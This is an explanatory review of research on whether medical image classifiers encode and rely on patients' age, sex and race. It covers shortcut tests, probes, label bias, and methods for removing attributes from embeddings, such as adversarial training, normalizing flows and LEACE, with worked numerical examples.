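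Askari and Golnari did measure errors at a cut-off, and found a clear effect for age. They erased the linear traces of age, sex and race together from CheXpert embeddings and trained new classifiers on the result. The underdiagnosis gap between patients under 40 and the largest age group fell from 0.167 to 0.054 with BiomedCLIP, and from 0.136 to 0.101 with RAD-DINO. The changes in the gap between Black and White patients were too uncertain to show whether erasure had an effect. Erasure also lowered AUROC by 0.01 to 0.02, so it may have removed some information about disease, and each result comes from only three training runs. Still, both teams found signs that classifiers use age, and neither found good evidence that they use sex or race linearly.

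### Turning the encoding up and down

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, propose a test that varies the encoding during training. It allows for attributes like age, which affect the risk of many diseases and can be medically relevant. They count an attribute's effect as a shortcut only if it makes error rates less equal without considerably improving performance. For age, the test works as follows:

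1. Add a second prediction layer to the disease network, so that the same embedding also has to predict age.
2. Scale the adjustments that the age layer makes to the backbone during training. Positive values strengthen the encoding of age, and negative values weaken it.
3. Train models at 25 different values, with five random starting points each, for 125 models in all.
4. Freeze each model and measure how accurately a new probe can estimate age from its embeddings. Also measure how much its true-positive and false-positive rates change with patients' age.
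5. Discard models with an AUROC below 0.8, and check whether stronger encoding goes with less equal error rates among the rest.

In step 2, the researchers change the encoding deliberately, which is the main advantage over comparing models that happen to differ. They tried the test on effusion in a public set of X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, where patients with effusion were about three years older on average than those without. They also made two other versions of the set by discarding some patients, one with a difference of 11 years and one with no difference. They also tested race and cardiomegaly in CheXpert, and age and acne in a collection of skin images. In the table, a positive correlation means that stronger encoding went with less equal error rates.

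| Task | Attribute | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | Age | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, age difference widened | Age | 0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, age difference removed | Age | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Cardiomegaly | Race | 0.47 | below 0.001 |
| Acne | Age | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The effusion results are what we would expect if the test works. They also include the most direct evidence that knowing a model encodes an attribute tells us little about whether it is fair. Among models that encoded age about equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance varied by an average of 1.6% per decade of patients' age when the training data were balanced, and by 47% when they were skewed. Age helped predict effusion in the skewed data but not in the balanced data.

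The acne result is less clear than Brown and colleagues suggest, and is better described as undecided. Patients with acne were almost 19 years younger than the others, the model encoded age strongly, and it was much worse at spotting acne in older patients. Since the correlation of 0.18 was not significant, the researchers conclude that shortcut learning does not seem to be the cause. But 0.18 is close to the 0.22 that they count as a shortcut for effusion.

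A positive result shows that, for a given dataset and type of network, changing the encoding changes fairness. The test does not measure how much of the gap the shortcut explains, and the intervention can have side effects. With the original effusion data, for example, weakening the encoding of age also lowered diagnostic performance, so the backbone probably lost some information about disease. The test also needs access to the training data and enough computing power to train 125 models, and a hospital that buys a finished product is unlikely to have both.

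The cardiomegaly result is the best evidence here that a disease model used race as a shortcut. It does not directly contradict the result from Kim and colleagues, who froze their foundation models and trained only a linear classifier on top. Brown and colleagues also trained the backbone, which gives a network far more freedom to develop a shortcut. Hospitals and developers often adapt foundation models by training the backbone too, and Kim and colleagues leave open whether their result would hold in that case.

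### Detectors that work on embeddings alone

An auditor who has only the embeddings might use a package such as *ShortKit-ML*, a suite of 13 detectors by Cajas and colleagues. Three of the detectors always raise an alarm, even when there is no signal, so their alarms alone are not evidence of one. These three check for a main direction of difference between groups, for small subsets of the embedding that are enough to identify the group, and for demographic parity.

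To prevent false alarms, the researchers count how many detectors agree. False alarms disappeared when they required agreement from seven of the 12 detectors that can run on artificial data. However, a rule this strict can evidently miss real encoding. Only five detectors picked up a weak signal that the researchers had planted, and on MIMIC-CXR no attribute reached seven in the full set of patients, even though sex is easy to recover from those embeddings.

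Better detectors would still not show whether a model uses the attribute, because the package tests only for conditional leakage. This is information in an embedding about the attribute beyond what the diagnosis already provides. Cajas and colleagues say that an alarm calls for further investigation and does not establish reliance or harm.

### When the labels give a model a reason to use the group

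Ordinary training rewards a model for matching the recorded labels, whether or not they are right. If doctors have missed a disease more often in one group, a model can match the labels better by recognising that group. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, show that the result depends on separability, meaning how easily the group can be recognised from the image. They start from an identity in probability theory:

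P(y | x) = Σₐ P(y | x, a) × P(a | x),

where x is the image, y the recorded label and a the group. The prediction for an image is an average of the predictions for each group, weighted by how likely the patient is to belong to it. When the image reveals the group, one weight is close to 1 and the model can learn a separate rule for each group. When it does not, everyone gets the same blend.

Suppose a certain kind of image is equally common in groups A and B, and 55% of the patients who have it are truly ill in each group. Doctors have recorded a quarter of the ill patients in group B as healthy, so the training data show disease in 55% of these patients in group A and 41% in group B. If the image reveals the group, a model with a 50% cut-off flags the patients in group A and misses the ill patients in group B. If the image does not reveal the group, the model learns the average, 48%, and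 misses the ill patients in both. An auditor comparing the groups would then find no gap, although the wrong labels had harmed both. But if 60% were truly ill, the average would be 52.5% and the model would flag everyone with this kind of image, because the correct labels from group A would offset the wrong ones in group B.

The researchers tested this on 11 combinations of dataset and attribute. Separability ranged from an AUROC of 0.64, for sex in retinal photographs, to 0.99, for sex in MIMIC-CXR. In each training set, they relabelled a random 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy. They then trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, and tested all of them on unaltered labels. Where separability was below 0.9, the altered labels did no statistically significant harm. Above 0.9, accuracy generally fell more in the mislabelled group as separability rose,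 while the other group was mostly unaffected.

The results fit the theory, but they do not establish 0.9 as a general threshold. All six combinations above it involve chest X-rays, and all five below it involve skin images or retinal photographs. Image type or dataset size could account for some of the difference.

Jones and colleagues also ran probes on the trained models. With the altered labels, models encoded the group more strongly where the images contained more information about it, but there was no significant relationship with the original labels. This suggests that biased labels can lead a model to encode a group as well as use it, which fits Kim and colleagues' finding that classifiers rely on whatever is associated with the label. If labels depend on the signs of disease in the same way in every group, information about the group doesn't help a model predict them.

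Labels can depend on the group for other reasons, and not all of them make it unfair for a model to use the group. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) distinguishes differences in how a disease presents, in how common it is, and in how accurately it was recorded. In one example, a language model extracted a dataset's labels from radiology reports and made more mistakes in one language than in another. A model that used the patient's group would reproduce those mistakes. But if a disease really is more common in one group at the hospital where the model will run, using the group could make its predictions more accurate. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the labels were produced. None of the tests above can do it, because the same data can fit opposing accounts of what caused the difference.

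## Can a model be trained not to encode the attribute?

To stop a model from using race, sex or age, developers can try to keep that information out of its embeddings during training. Researchers have proposed many methods, most of which reduce what a probe can recover, but few remove all of the information. The checks developers run during training can also make removal look complete when it is not.

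The methods aim for one of two kinds of invariance. Marginal invariance means that embeddings have the same distribution in every group, so a probe cannot predict the group better than chance. Class-conditional invariance means that the distribution is the same in every group among patients with the same diagnosis. When a disease is more common in one group, an embedding that contains only a perfect diagnosis, as in the earlier example, is class-conditionally invariant but not marginally invariant.

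### Training against an adversary

The best-known method comes from research on a different problem. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, wanted a network trained on one kind of data to work on another, such as a network that learns from film reviews and then has to judge book reviews. They trained it to produce embeddings that did not reveal which kind of data an example came from. The same procedure can target a patient's sex. It adds a second predictor, called the adversary, which predicts sex from the embedding. Each training step then works as follows:

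1. The backbone turns a batch of X-rays into embeddings.
2. The disease layer predicts the diagnosis from the embeddings, and the adversary predicts sex from them.
3. The training program adjusts the disease layer to reduce the error on the diagnosis, and the adversary to reduce the error on sex.
4. It adjusts the backbone to reduce the error on the diagnosis and increase the error on sex.

The backbone and the disease layer therefore minimise

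L_disease − λ × L_sex,

while the adversary minimises L_sex. L_disease and L_sex are the two errors, and λ sets how much weight removal gets. Suppose that raising one of the backbone's weights would reduce the disease error at a rate of 0.5 and the sex error at a rate of 0.3. With λ = 1, the total falls at a rate of 0.2, so training raises the weight, though more slowly than ordinary training would. With λ = 2, the total rises at a rate of 0.1, so training lowers the weight and the diagnosis gets slightly worse.

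Standard training software only reduces errors, so step 4 needs a workaround. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) describes a gradient reversal layer placed between the backbone and the adversary. The layer passes the embedding forward unchanged, but multiplies the correction for the sex error by −λ before passing it back to the backbone. A network trained this way is called a domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN. The shortcut test by Brown and colleagues does much the same when it weakens the encoding of age.

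DANN trains for marginal invariance, which can conflict with predicting the diagnosis. If more men than women have the disease, an embedding that reveals the disease also helps to predict sex, so training can raise the adversary's error by removing signs of illness from the embedding. The conditional version, CDANN, avoids this by giving the adversary the true diagnosis along with the embedding. The adversary can then use the difference in prevalence whatever the embedding contains, so removing signs of illness brings no benefit. The backbone is penalized only for what the embedding reveals about sex beyond the diagnosis.

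### Matching the groups' distributions

Other methods measure how far apart the groups' embeddings are, without using an adversary. The simplest adds a penalty for the distance between the group averages, but groups can have the same average and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose an embedding is a single number that is −1 for half of men, 1 for the other half, and 0 for all women. Both averages are 0, yet a classifier could identify every patient's sex from the number.

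The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) detects this kind of difference. It uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two embeddings are. One example is k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖²), which is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. If m and m′ are the embeddings of two randomly chosen men, and w and w′ those of two women, then

MMD² = average k(m, m′) + average k(w, w′) − 2 × average k(m, w).

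In the example, the three averages are 0.51, 1 and 0.37, so MMD² is 0.77. If the women's values were also −1 or 1 equally often, MMD² would be 0. The developer multiplies MMD² by a chosen weight, adds it to the disease error and trains as usual. To aim for class-conditional invariance, the developer computes MMD² separately for ill and healthy patients.

Training estimates the penalty from small batches of patients, so the estimate is unreliable for small groups. *Drop the shortcuts* (Wang, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) lists this instability among the method's drawbacks. In the paper's version of MIMIC-CXR, 4.3% of patients are Asian, so a batch of 128 images would contain only five or six images of Asian patients.

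A low MMD also does not guarantee that every probe will fail. Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, designed a method that does set a limit on every possible probe. A normalizing flow is a network whose steps can all be reversed, so each embedding corresponds to exactly one input. They train a separate flow for each group, and train the flows to make the two sets of embeddings overlap. Reversibility lets them calculate how common embeddings near any point z are in a group:

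log p_embedding(z) = log p_data(x) + log |det(dx/dz)|.

Here x is the input that the group's flow turns into z, p_data(x) is how common such inputs are in the group, and the last term corrects for how much the flow stretches or squeezes the data around x.

The best possible probe picks the group with the higher value of p_embedding at z. Let Δ be the share of group B that this probe labels B, minus the share of group A that it labels B. If the groups are the same size, no probe can be right more than (1 + Δ)/2 of the time, which is 55% when Δ = 0.1.

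Balunović and colleagues compared flows with adversarial training on an artificial problem where the group can be hidden completely without losing the label. Each case has two coordinates. The first is near 3 or −3 in both groups, while the second is near 3 in group A and near −3 in group B. The label is 1 if the two coordinates have the same sign. Reversing both signs in group B makes the groups identical, and the sign of the first coordinate then gives the label. Over 100 runs from different random starting points, the flows reliably hid the group and preserved the label, while adversarial training rarely hid the group.

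The limit is only as accurate as the estimates of p_data. Balunović and colleagues worked with tables of the kind used to assess loans and insurance, and their limits held up in practice. Estimating how common a particular X-ray is would be much harder, because each image has tens of thousands of pixels. Choosing the right flow also requires each patient's group, so a hospital would have to record race to hide it from the model. *Fair Group-Shared Representations with Normalizing Flows* (2022) describes a version that requires the group only during training. It uses one flow for all patients and another for a single reference group. A record passes forward through the shared flow and then backward through the reference group's flow, which makes it resemble a record from the reference group.

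### Splitting the embedding in two

Disentanglement methods let a network learn the attribute but keep it in a separate part of the embedding. *FairREAD* (Gao, Hao and Zhou, 2024) does this for sex, race and age in CheXpert. It trains one network to predict these attributes and then another to detect disease, with penalties that discourage overlap between the two sets of embeddings.

For one of these penalties, picture a table for each network, with a row for every patient and a column for every number in the embedding. Gao and colleagues find the few patterns across patients that best summarise the demographic network's table. For each column c of the disease network's table, they then calculate

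‖Sᵀc‖² / ‖c‖²,

where S contains those patterns. The result is the share of the column that a weighted sum of the patterns can reproduce. It is 0 if the column is at right angles to all of them and 1 if they reproduce it completely. Another penalty reduces the covariance between the two sets of embeddings.

Both penalties act only on linear overlap. Suppose one column is 1 in men and −1 in women, and another is 0 in women and either −1 or 1, equally often, in men. The two columns have no linear overlap, although each reveals sex perfectly. Gao and colleagues also use an adversary, which can detect nonlinear traces, but they note that adversarial training can be unstable. Their system then gives the disease network the patient's recorded attributes, because age or sex can be medically relevant. The goal is to let the attributes affect the prediction by a known route while removing what the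 network would otherwise have learned about them from the image.

*Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records* (Lu and Xu, 2026) applies a similar idea to patients with diabetes. The model uses diagnoses, laboratory tests, medication and other data from 130 US hospitals to predict whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days. Lu and Xu designed it to separate factors that predict readmission in every racial group from factors that vary between groups. The dataset has 76,099 records from White patients and only 641 from Asian patients. To make up for gaps in the training data, they also train a generative model that adds artificial records.

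Lu and Xu's evaluation does not show whether their model encodes race. They trained each model on a single racial group and tested it on the other three. Each model therefore learned to align real records with artificial ones from the same group, and never had records from two races to align. The paper reports accuracy, AUROC and two measures of the gaps between groups, but none of these shows how well a probe could recover race.

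### Distorting the images

Wang and colleagues used a simpler method that needs no demographic labels. They randomly distorted the training images, on the theory that a network will not learn demographic patterns that keep changing. They rotated chest X-rays by up to 90° in either direction, slanted them by up to 45°, shrank them to as little as 40% of their size, and applied a fisheye effect centred on a random point. For brain MRI they used milder settings, with rotations of no more than 10°.

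They first trained networks to predict race, age and sex directly from MIMIC-CXR images. The AUROCs for some of the groups were:

| Group to identify | Original images | Distorted images |
|---|---|---|
| Asian patients | 0.937 | 0.712 |
| Black patients | 0.954 | 0.826 |
| White patients | 0.950 | 0.821 |
| Patients under 40 | 0.965 | 0.843 |
| Patients aged 60 to 80 | 0.795 | 0.581 |
| Women or men | 0.992 | 0.986 |

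The distortions hid part of the signal for race and age but almost none for sex, presumably because a rotated or slanted X-ray still shows the anatomical differences between men and women. The result is weak evidence of what a disease model would encode from ordinary images, because the researchers distorted the test images too. In brain MRI, the AUROC for sex fell from 0.856 to 0.555, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. That estimate is imprecise because the test set had only 243 images (95% confidence interval 0.468 to 0.641).

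In another experiment, Wang and colleagues used linear probes to look for race, age and sex in networks trained to detect disease. The probes did worse on networks trained with distorted images, although nonlinear probes might have found more information about these attributes.

### What a new probe recovers

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that a model can still encode an attribute when the adversary's accuracy has fallen to chance. They trained networks on about 160,000 tweets to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. The protected attributes were gender, age and race, with race inferred from the tweet author's location and choice of words. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right 50% of the time.

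During adversarial training, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze each network and trained a new probe on its embeddings. The probe had the same design as the adversary and used the same tweets, but it was right more often:

| Task | Attribute | Probe accuracy after ordinary training | Probe accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
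| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed some of the information about race but very little about gender or age. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, the probe for race in the sentiment network was even more accurate, at 59.7%.

Strengthening the adversary helped only sometimes. Elazar and Goldberg enlarged it from 300 units to as many as 8,000, which reduced leakage in some settings and increased it in others. When they raised λ to 5, the network never predicted sentiment better than chance. Training against five adversaries at once lowered the probe's accuracy for race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn its task.

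### Why the adversary's accuracy is misleading

One possible explanation is that the network had learned to hide race only in the tweets it trained on. Elazar and Goldberg checked this by training probes on 90% of the training tweets and testing them on the other 10%. The probes were still right 58% to 64% of the time, so the network's representations of the training tweets also encoded race.

A better explanation is that the adversary lags behind the backbone. Its error on a patient is −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigns to the patient's true sex. An adversary that guesses assigns 50% and has an error of 0.69. One that assigns only 10% to the true sex is confidently wrong and has an error of 2.30. Training rewards the backbone for increasing this error, so the reward is larger when the adversary is confidently wrong than when it guesses. But the backbone can make the adversary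 reliably wrong only if the embedding still encodes sex.

For example, suppose one number in the embedding is positive for men and negative for women, and the adversary has learned this. Training the network can raise the adversary's error by reversing the signs. The adversary then learns the reversed code, and training can reverse the signs again. Averaged over many steps, the adversary's accuracy may be close to 50%, even though sex can be read from the number at almost every step. A probe trained after the network is frozen only has to learn one code, because the signs no longer change. This would explain how a probe of the same design, using the same data, could predict sex when the adversary could not.

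An adversary can also be too weak. Balunović and colleagues point out that adversarial training protects only against the type of adversary it uses, and they found that larger networks could recover attributes that several adversarial methods were supposed to have removed. They also note that the competing goals make the problem hard to optimise. Training may settle on a suboptimal solution, as probably happened in their artificial example.

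### A wider re-test

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, tested eight removal methods on six standard datasets, including records of income, credit and reoffending. They trained each method with different weights on removal, from none to the maximum, and repeated this on 15 random splits of each dataset. To find the probe that best predicts the attribute, they used software that searches many types of model and many settings. In all, they trained about 225,000 models and ran the probe search 110,000 times.

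For four of the methods, probes predicted the attribute well above chance at many or all settings. These included adversarial training with gradient reversal, a method that matches group averages, and a flow that gathers information about the attribute into one number and sets that number to zero. For the other four, probe performance approached chance when the weight on removal was high. Three of these add random noise to the embedding, and the fourth rounds the embedding's numbers to a few possible values.

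Cerrato and colleagues offer a theorem to explain the difference. If a network never turns two different inputs into the same embedding, then

I(Z; S) = I(X; S),

where X is the input, Z the embedding, S the attribute, and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The reason is that someone could in principle work back from the embedding to the input, and then read off anything the input reveals. Such a network can rearrange information about sex but cannot delete it. Rounding deletes information by giving different patients the same embedding. Noise deletes it by making their embeddings overlap. If men and women differ by 0.1 on a number and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the best probe using that number alone has an AUROC of only 0.53.

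The theorem has limited relevance to clinical models. Networks that read X-rays usually contain a function called ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero, so different images can produce the same embedding, and the theorem does not apply when they do. It also does not apply to separate flows trained for each group. In the sign-reversal example, a case from group A at (3, 3) and one from group B at (−3, −3) end up at the same point. Even when the information is still present, it can be encoded in too complex a way for any practical probe to find. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence than the theorem. They include an adversarial network that used ReLU, and it did not remove the attribute consistently either.

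Results on chest X-rays also depend heavily on the method. In 2026, Parikh and colleagues used flows adapted from Balunović and colleagues' design to lower a probe's AUROC for sex from 0.98 to about 0.6, which is still better than chance (0.5). DANN and CDANN left the AUROC near 0.95.

### Checking a claim of removal

A developer who claims to have removed an attribute should freeze the model and train new probes to predict the attribute from its embeddings. Neither the adversary's accuracy nor a small gap between groups in the model's decisions can replace this test. Cerrato and colleagues found that adversarial training on reoffending data led to similar decisions for both groups, while probes could still recover the attribute. They point out that when the attribute is correlated with the label, a classifier can look fair because it is bad at its task.

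The developer should use several types of probe, including nonlinear ones, because Parikh and colleagues found that nonlinear probes recovered information from chest X-ray embeddings that linear probes missed. If the target is class-conditional invariance, the developer should also test the probes separately among ill and healthy patients. If the method adds noise, the developer should also apply the probes to averaged embeddings, because someone could cancel much of the noise by embedding the same scan many times and averaging the results.

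The test patients should not have been used to train either the model or the probes. Many patients have several X-rays, so the data has to be split by patient, not by image. Ideally, some of the test patients should come from the hospital that will use the model. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that nobody can guarantee a representation is fair without data from the population on which it will be used. The test also needs enough patients to rule out a meaningful signal, and 243 brain scans are too few for that.

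The developer also has to show that the model still detects disease. If a network gave every patient the same embedding, no probe could recover the attribute from it, but the network couldn't detect disease either. Some of the networks that Elazar and Goldberg trained against strong adversaries did no better than chance on their main task.

Passing all these checks would not prove that the attribute is gone, because a better probe or more data might still recover it. The limit from Balunović and colleagues applies to every probe, but only if the estimated distributions are right, which is also best tested on data from new patients.

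## Can the attribute be erased from a finished model's embeddings?

The methods above all work during training, so only the people who train a network can use them. Hospitals increasingly start from a foundation model that somebody else trained. In an extreme case, users could reach Google's chest X-ray foundation model only through a restricted interface that returned 1,376 numbers for each X-ray, according to *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings* (Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues, 2023). A hospital in that position can still change the numbers before it trains a prediction layer on them, even though it can't change the model that produces them.

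Concept erasure uses a fixed transformation to remove the attribute from a finished model's embeddings. The hospital fits the transformation once, on patients whose race, sex or age it has recorded, and then applies it to every embedding. Most methods aim only to prevent linear probes from predicting the attribute, because that problem has an exact solution.

### Repeated projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method called iterative nullspace projection:

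1. Train a linear probe to predict the attribute. Its weights define a direction in the embedding.
2. Remove the part of every embedding that lies along this direction, so that the probe gives everyone the same score.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe beats guessing.

The removal is repeated because several directions can each reveal part of the attribute. In a test on word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words), a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds of removal. A small neural network still classified 85% correctly.

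Each round also discards information unrelated to the attribute. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) used the method to remove part-of-speech information from the language model BERT's embeddings. After 20 rounds had removed 360 dimensions, a linear probe could still predict part of speech better than chance. Repeated rounds may be unnecessary. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) removed only the direction that joins the two groups' average embeddings. This hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds did, and disturbed the rest of the embedding less.

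### LEACE

Belrose and colleagues proved that a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average embedding. This condition is called linear guardedness.

The proof in one direction is short. A linear probe's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average embedding. The usual measures of error are convex, so spreading a group's outputs around their average can't reduce the group's average error. The probe therefore does no better than it would if every patient had their group's average embedding. If those averages are equal, it does no better than giving every patient the same output.

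Many transformations make the averages equal. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) is the linear one that moves the embeddings the least, measured by average squared distance. It turns an embedding x into

r(x) = x − Σ^½ P Σ^−½ (x − μ),

where μ is the average embedding and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. From right to left, the formula

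- subtracts the average embedding,
- rescales the result so that its numbers are uncorrelated and vary equally (multiplying by Σ^−½),
- keeps only the part that correlates with the attribute (multiplying by P), and
- undoes the rescaling (multiplying by Σ^½).

It then subtracts all this from the original embedding. For an attribute with two groups, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − c × [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c],

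where c lists each number's covariance with the attribute. The first bracket is the best linear guess at the attribute, measured from its average. LEACE subtracts from each number whatever a straight-line relationship with that guess explains. It needs recorded attributes for fitting, but not for new patients.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT embeddings of short biographies, which a classifier used to predict each person's profession. Erasing gender lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between men and women in how often the classifier predicted their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the erased embeddings, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 0.158. A hospital using a foundation model would train its own prediction layer after erasure, so the retrained result is more relevant to it.

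### An example with four kinds of patient

Suppose 100 patients each have an embedding of two numbers, (W, Z). W is 1 if the patient is ill, and Z is 1 if the patient belongs to a particular group.

| Patients | Ill? (W) | In the group? (Z) | First number after LEACE | Second number after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
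| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Both numbers have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, and their covariance is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15. Since the embedding contains Z, the best linear prediction of Z is Z itself. The best-fit line for predicting W from Z has a slope of 0.15/0.25 = 0.6. LEACE therefore replaces the first number with W − 0.6(Z − 0.5) and the second with a constant.

The first number now averages (40 × 0.7 − 10 × 0.3)/50 = 0.5 among patients with Z = 1, and (40 × 0.3 + 10 × 1.3)/50 = 0.5 among the others. A linear probe fitted to these patients can do no better than giving everyone a 50% chance of belonging to the group.

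The attribute is still there, though. Among ill patients, 0.7 means Z = 1 and 1.3 means Z = 0. Among healthy patients, −0.3 means Z = 1 and 0.3 means Z = 0. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can work out the group without error, and a nonlinear probe doesn't need the diagnosis, because all four values are different. The first number contained only the diagnosis before erasure, but LEACE has mixed the attribute into it.

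A better formula would not avoid this. Suppose that, in both groups, a linear score averages g₁ among ill patients and g₀ among healthy ones. Since 80% of one group and 20% of the other are ill, the groups' average scores differ by 0.6 × (g₁ − g₀). LEACE makes these averages equal, which requires g₁ = g₀, so the score has no linear signal for the diagnosis. He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that whenever a disease is more common in one group, an embedding cannot have equal group averages both overall and among patients with the same diagnosis unless it loses its linear signal for the disease.

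### How much does the diagnosis already reveal?

Some information about the attribute comes with the diagnosis, and no eraser can remove it without hiding the diagnosis too. He and colleagues calculate how well someone could predict the attribute from the diagnosis alone:

AUROC = 0.5 + |β|/2,

where β is the difference in prevalence between the groups. This diagnosis-only ceiling is 0.8 in the example above. With prevalences of 30% and 10%, as in the earlier example of a perfect diagnosis, it is 0.6.

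Anything beyond that is conditional leakage. To measure it, He and colleagues give a probe both the embedding and the diagnosis, and calculate its AUROC only from pairs of patients with the same diagnosis. A result above 0.5 means that the embedding contains information about the attribute that the diagnosis does not. Ravfogel and colleagues had already warned in 2020 that gender might be hidden across a set of biographies as a whole but still recoverable within one profession, such as nursing, so they trained each round's probe on people from a single, randomly chosen profession.

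He et al. tested LEACE on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The diagnosis was pneumothorax, and the attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, which doctors insert to drain air or fluid. The test used chest tubes in place of a protected attribute. They were convenient because experts had marked them on the images and none of the three foundation models had trained on this collection. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the images without a tube, which puts the ceiling at 0.886.

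These are the AUROCs for RAD-DINO, the main foundation model in the study. The last column shows a modified version of LEACE, explained below.

| What the probe or classifier predicts | Original | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tube, from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
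| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the embeddings passed two standard audits. The first checks that a linear probe trained to predict the attribute does no better than chance. The probe's AUROC was exactly 0.5, but the researchers tested it on the same patients they had used to fit LEACE, where the formula guarantees this result. The second checks that a probe predicts the attribute no better than the diagnosis alone does. The best probe scored 0.804, below the ceiling of 0.886 set by the diagnosis.

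But the conditional AUROC was 0.771 (95% interval 0.744 to 0.797), so the embeddings still contained a good deal of information about treatment. The second audit missed this because it compared pairs of images, one with a tube and one without, and about 80% of those pairs had different diagnoses. LEACE makes the ranking worse in such pairs, which can hide a strong signal among patients with the same diagnosis. In the four-patient example, ranking everyone by the first number gives an AUROC of 0.64 for the attribute, well below the ceiling of 0.8, even though anyone who knows the diagnosis can determine the attribute with certainty from that number.

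### Why the linear classifier got worse

LEACE lowered the linear classifier's AUROC for pneumothorax from 0.907 to 0.731. The example shows how this happens. Before erasure, the first number differed by 1 between ill and healthy patients. After erasure, it differs by only 0.4 (0.7 versus 0.3) between ill patients with Z = 1 and healthy patients with Z = 0, and these pairs make up 64% of all pairings of an ill patient with a healthy one. A cut-off at 0.5 would still separate ill from healthy perfectly in the example, but real measurements are noisy. If the first number had random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, erasure would lower its AUROC for the diagnosis from 0.92 to 0.79.

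In the X-rays, 73% of the loss came from pairs in which only one patient had a tube. The effect on pneumothorax detection is more worrying. The linear classifier's AUROC for telling tube-treated cases from patients with neither condition fell from 0.949 to 0.614. A developer might welcome some of that drop, because treated cases had been easier to detect than untreated ones, which suggests that the classifier used the tube as a shortcut. But the AUROC for untreated cases also fell, from 0.886 to 0.808, and doctors may not yet have noticed the collapsed lung in those patients.

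The neural network lost only 0.021 overall, because it could recover most of the diagnostic information from nonlinear patterns. Nonlinear probes could detect the tube in the same way. LEACE therefore mainly reduces the performance of linear models and mainly hides the tube from them.

### Erasing within each diagnosis

A modified version by He and colleagues, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), makes the groups' averages equal among ill patients and, separately, among healthy ones. It uses the same formula, except that P keeps the directions that correlate with the attribute within each diagnosis. There are at most two such directions. Fitting the transformation requires each patient's diagnosis and attribute, but applying it requires only the embedding.

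In the example, TC-LEACE leaves the first number unchanged and replaces the second with 0.5 + 0.6(W − 0.5). The second number becomes 0.8 for every ill patient and 0.2 for every healthy one, matching the shares of ill and healthy patients with Z = 1. The embedding then contains only the information about the group that the diagnosis gives.

On the X-rays, TC-LEACE recovered 76% of the AUROC that the linear classifier had lost under LEACE. Conditional leakage was about the same for both methods (0.767 with TC-LEACE, 0.771 with LEACE), so LEACE's larger loss of AUROC gave no extra privacy among patients with the same diagnosis. An auditor who looked only at leakage from the embedding alone would draw the wrong conclusion, because TC-LEACE scores worse there (0.857 against 0.804). It scores worse because it leaves in place the association between the attribute and the diagnosis.

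The evidence for TC-LEACE is narrower than these figures suggest. Each test set had only 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax, and the researchers had about 100 such images for estimating the direction to remove. A linear probe that knew the diagnosis scored slightly higher after TC-LEACE than after LEACE (0.624 against 0.606). When He and colleagues instead fitted the erasers on the embeddings to be released, the probe's score fell to about 0.5 after TC-LEACE and to between 0.53 and 0.56 after LEACE. This suggests that too little data, not the method, caused the earlier result.

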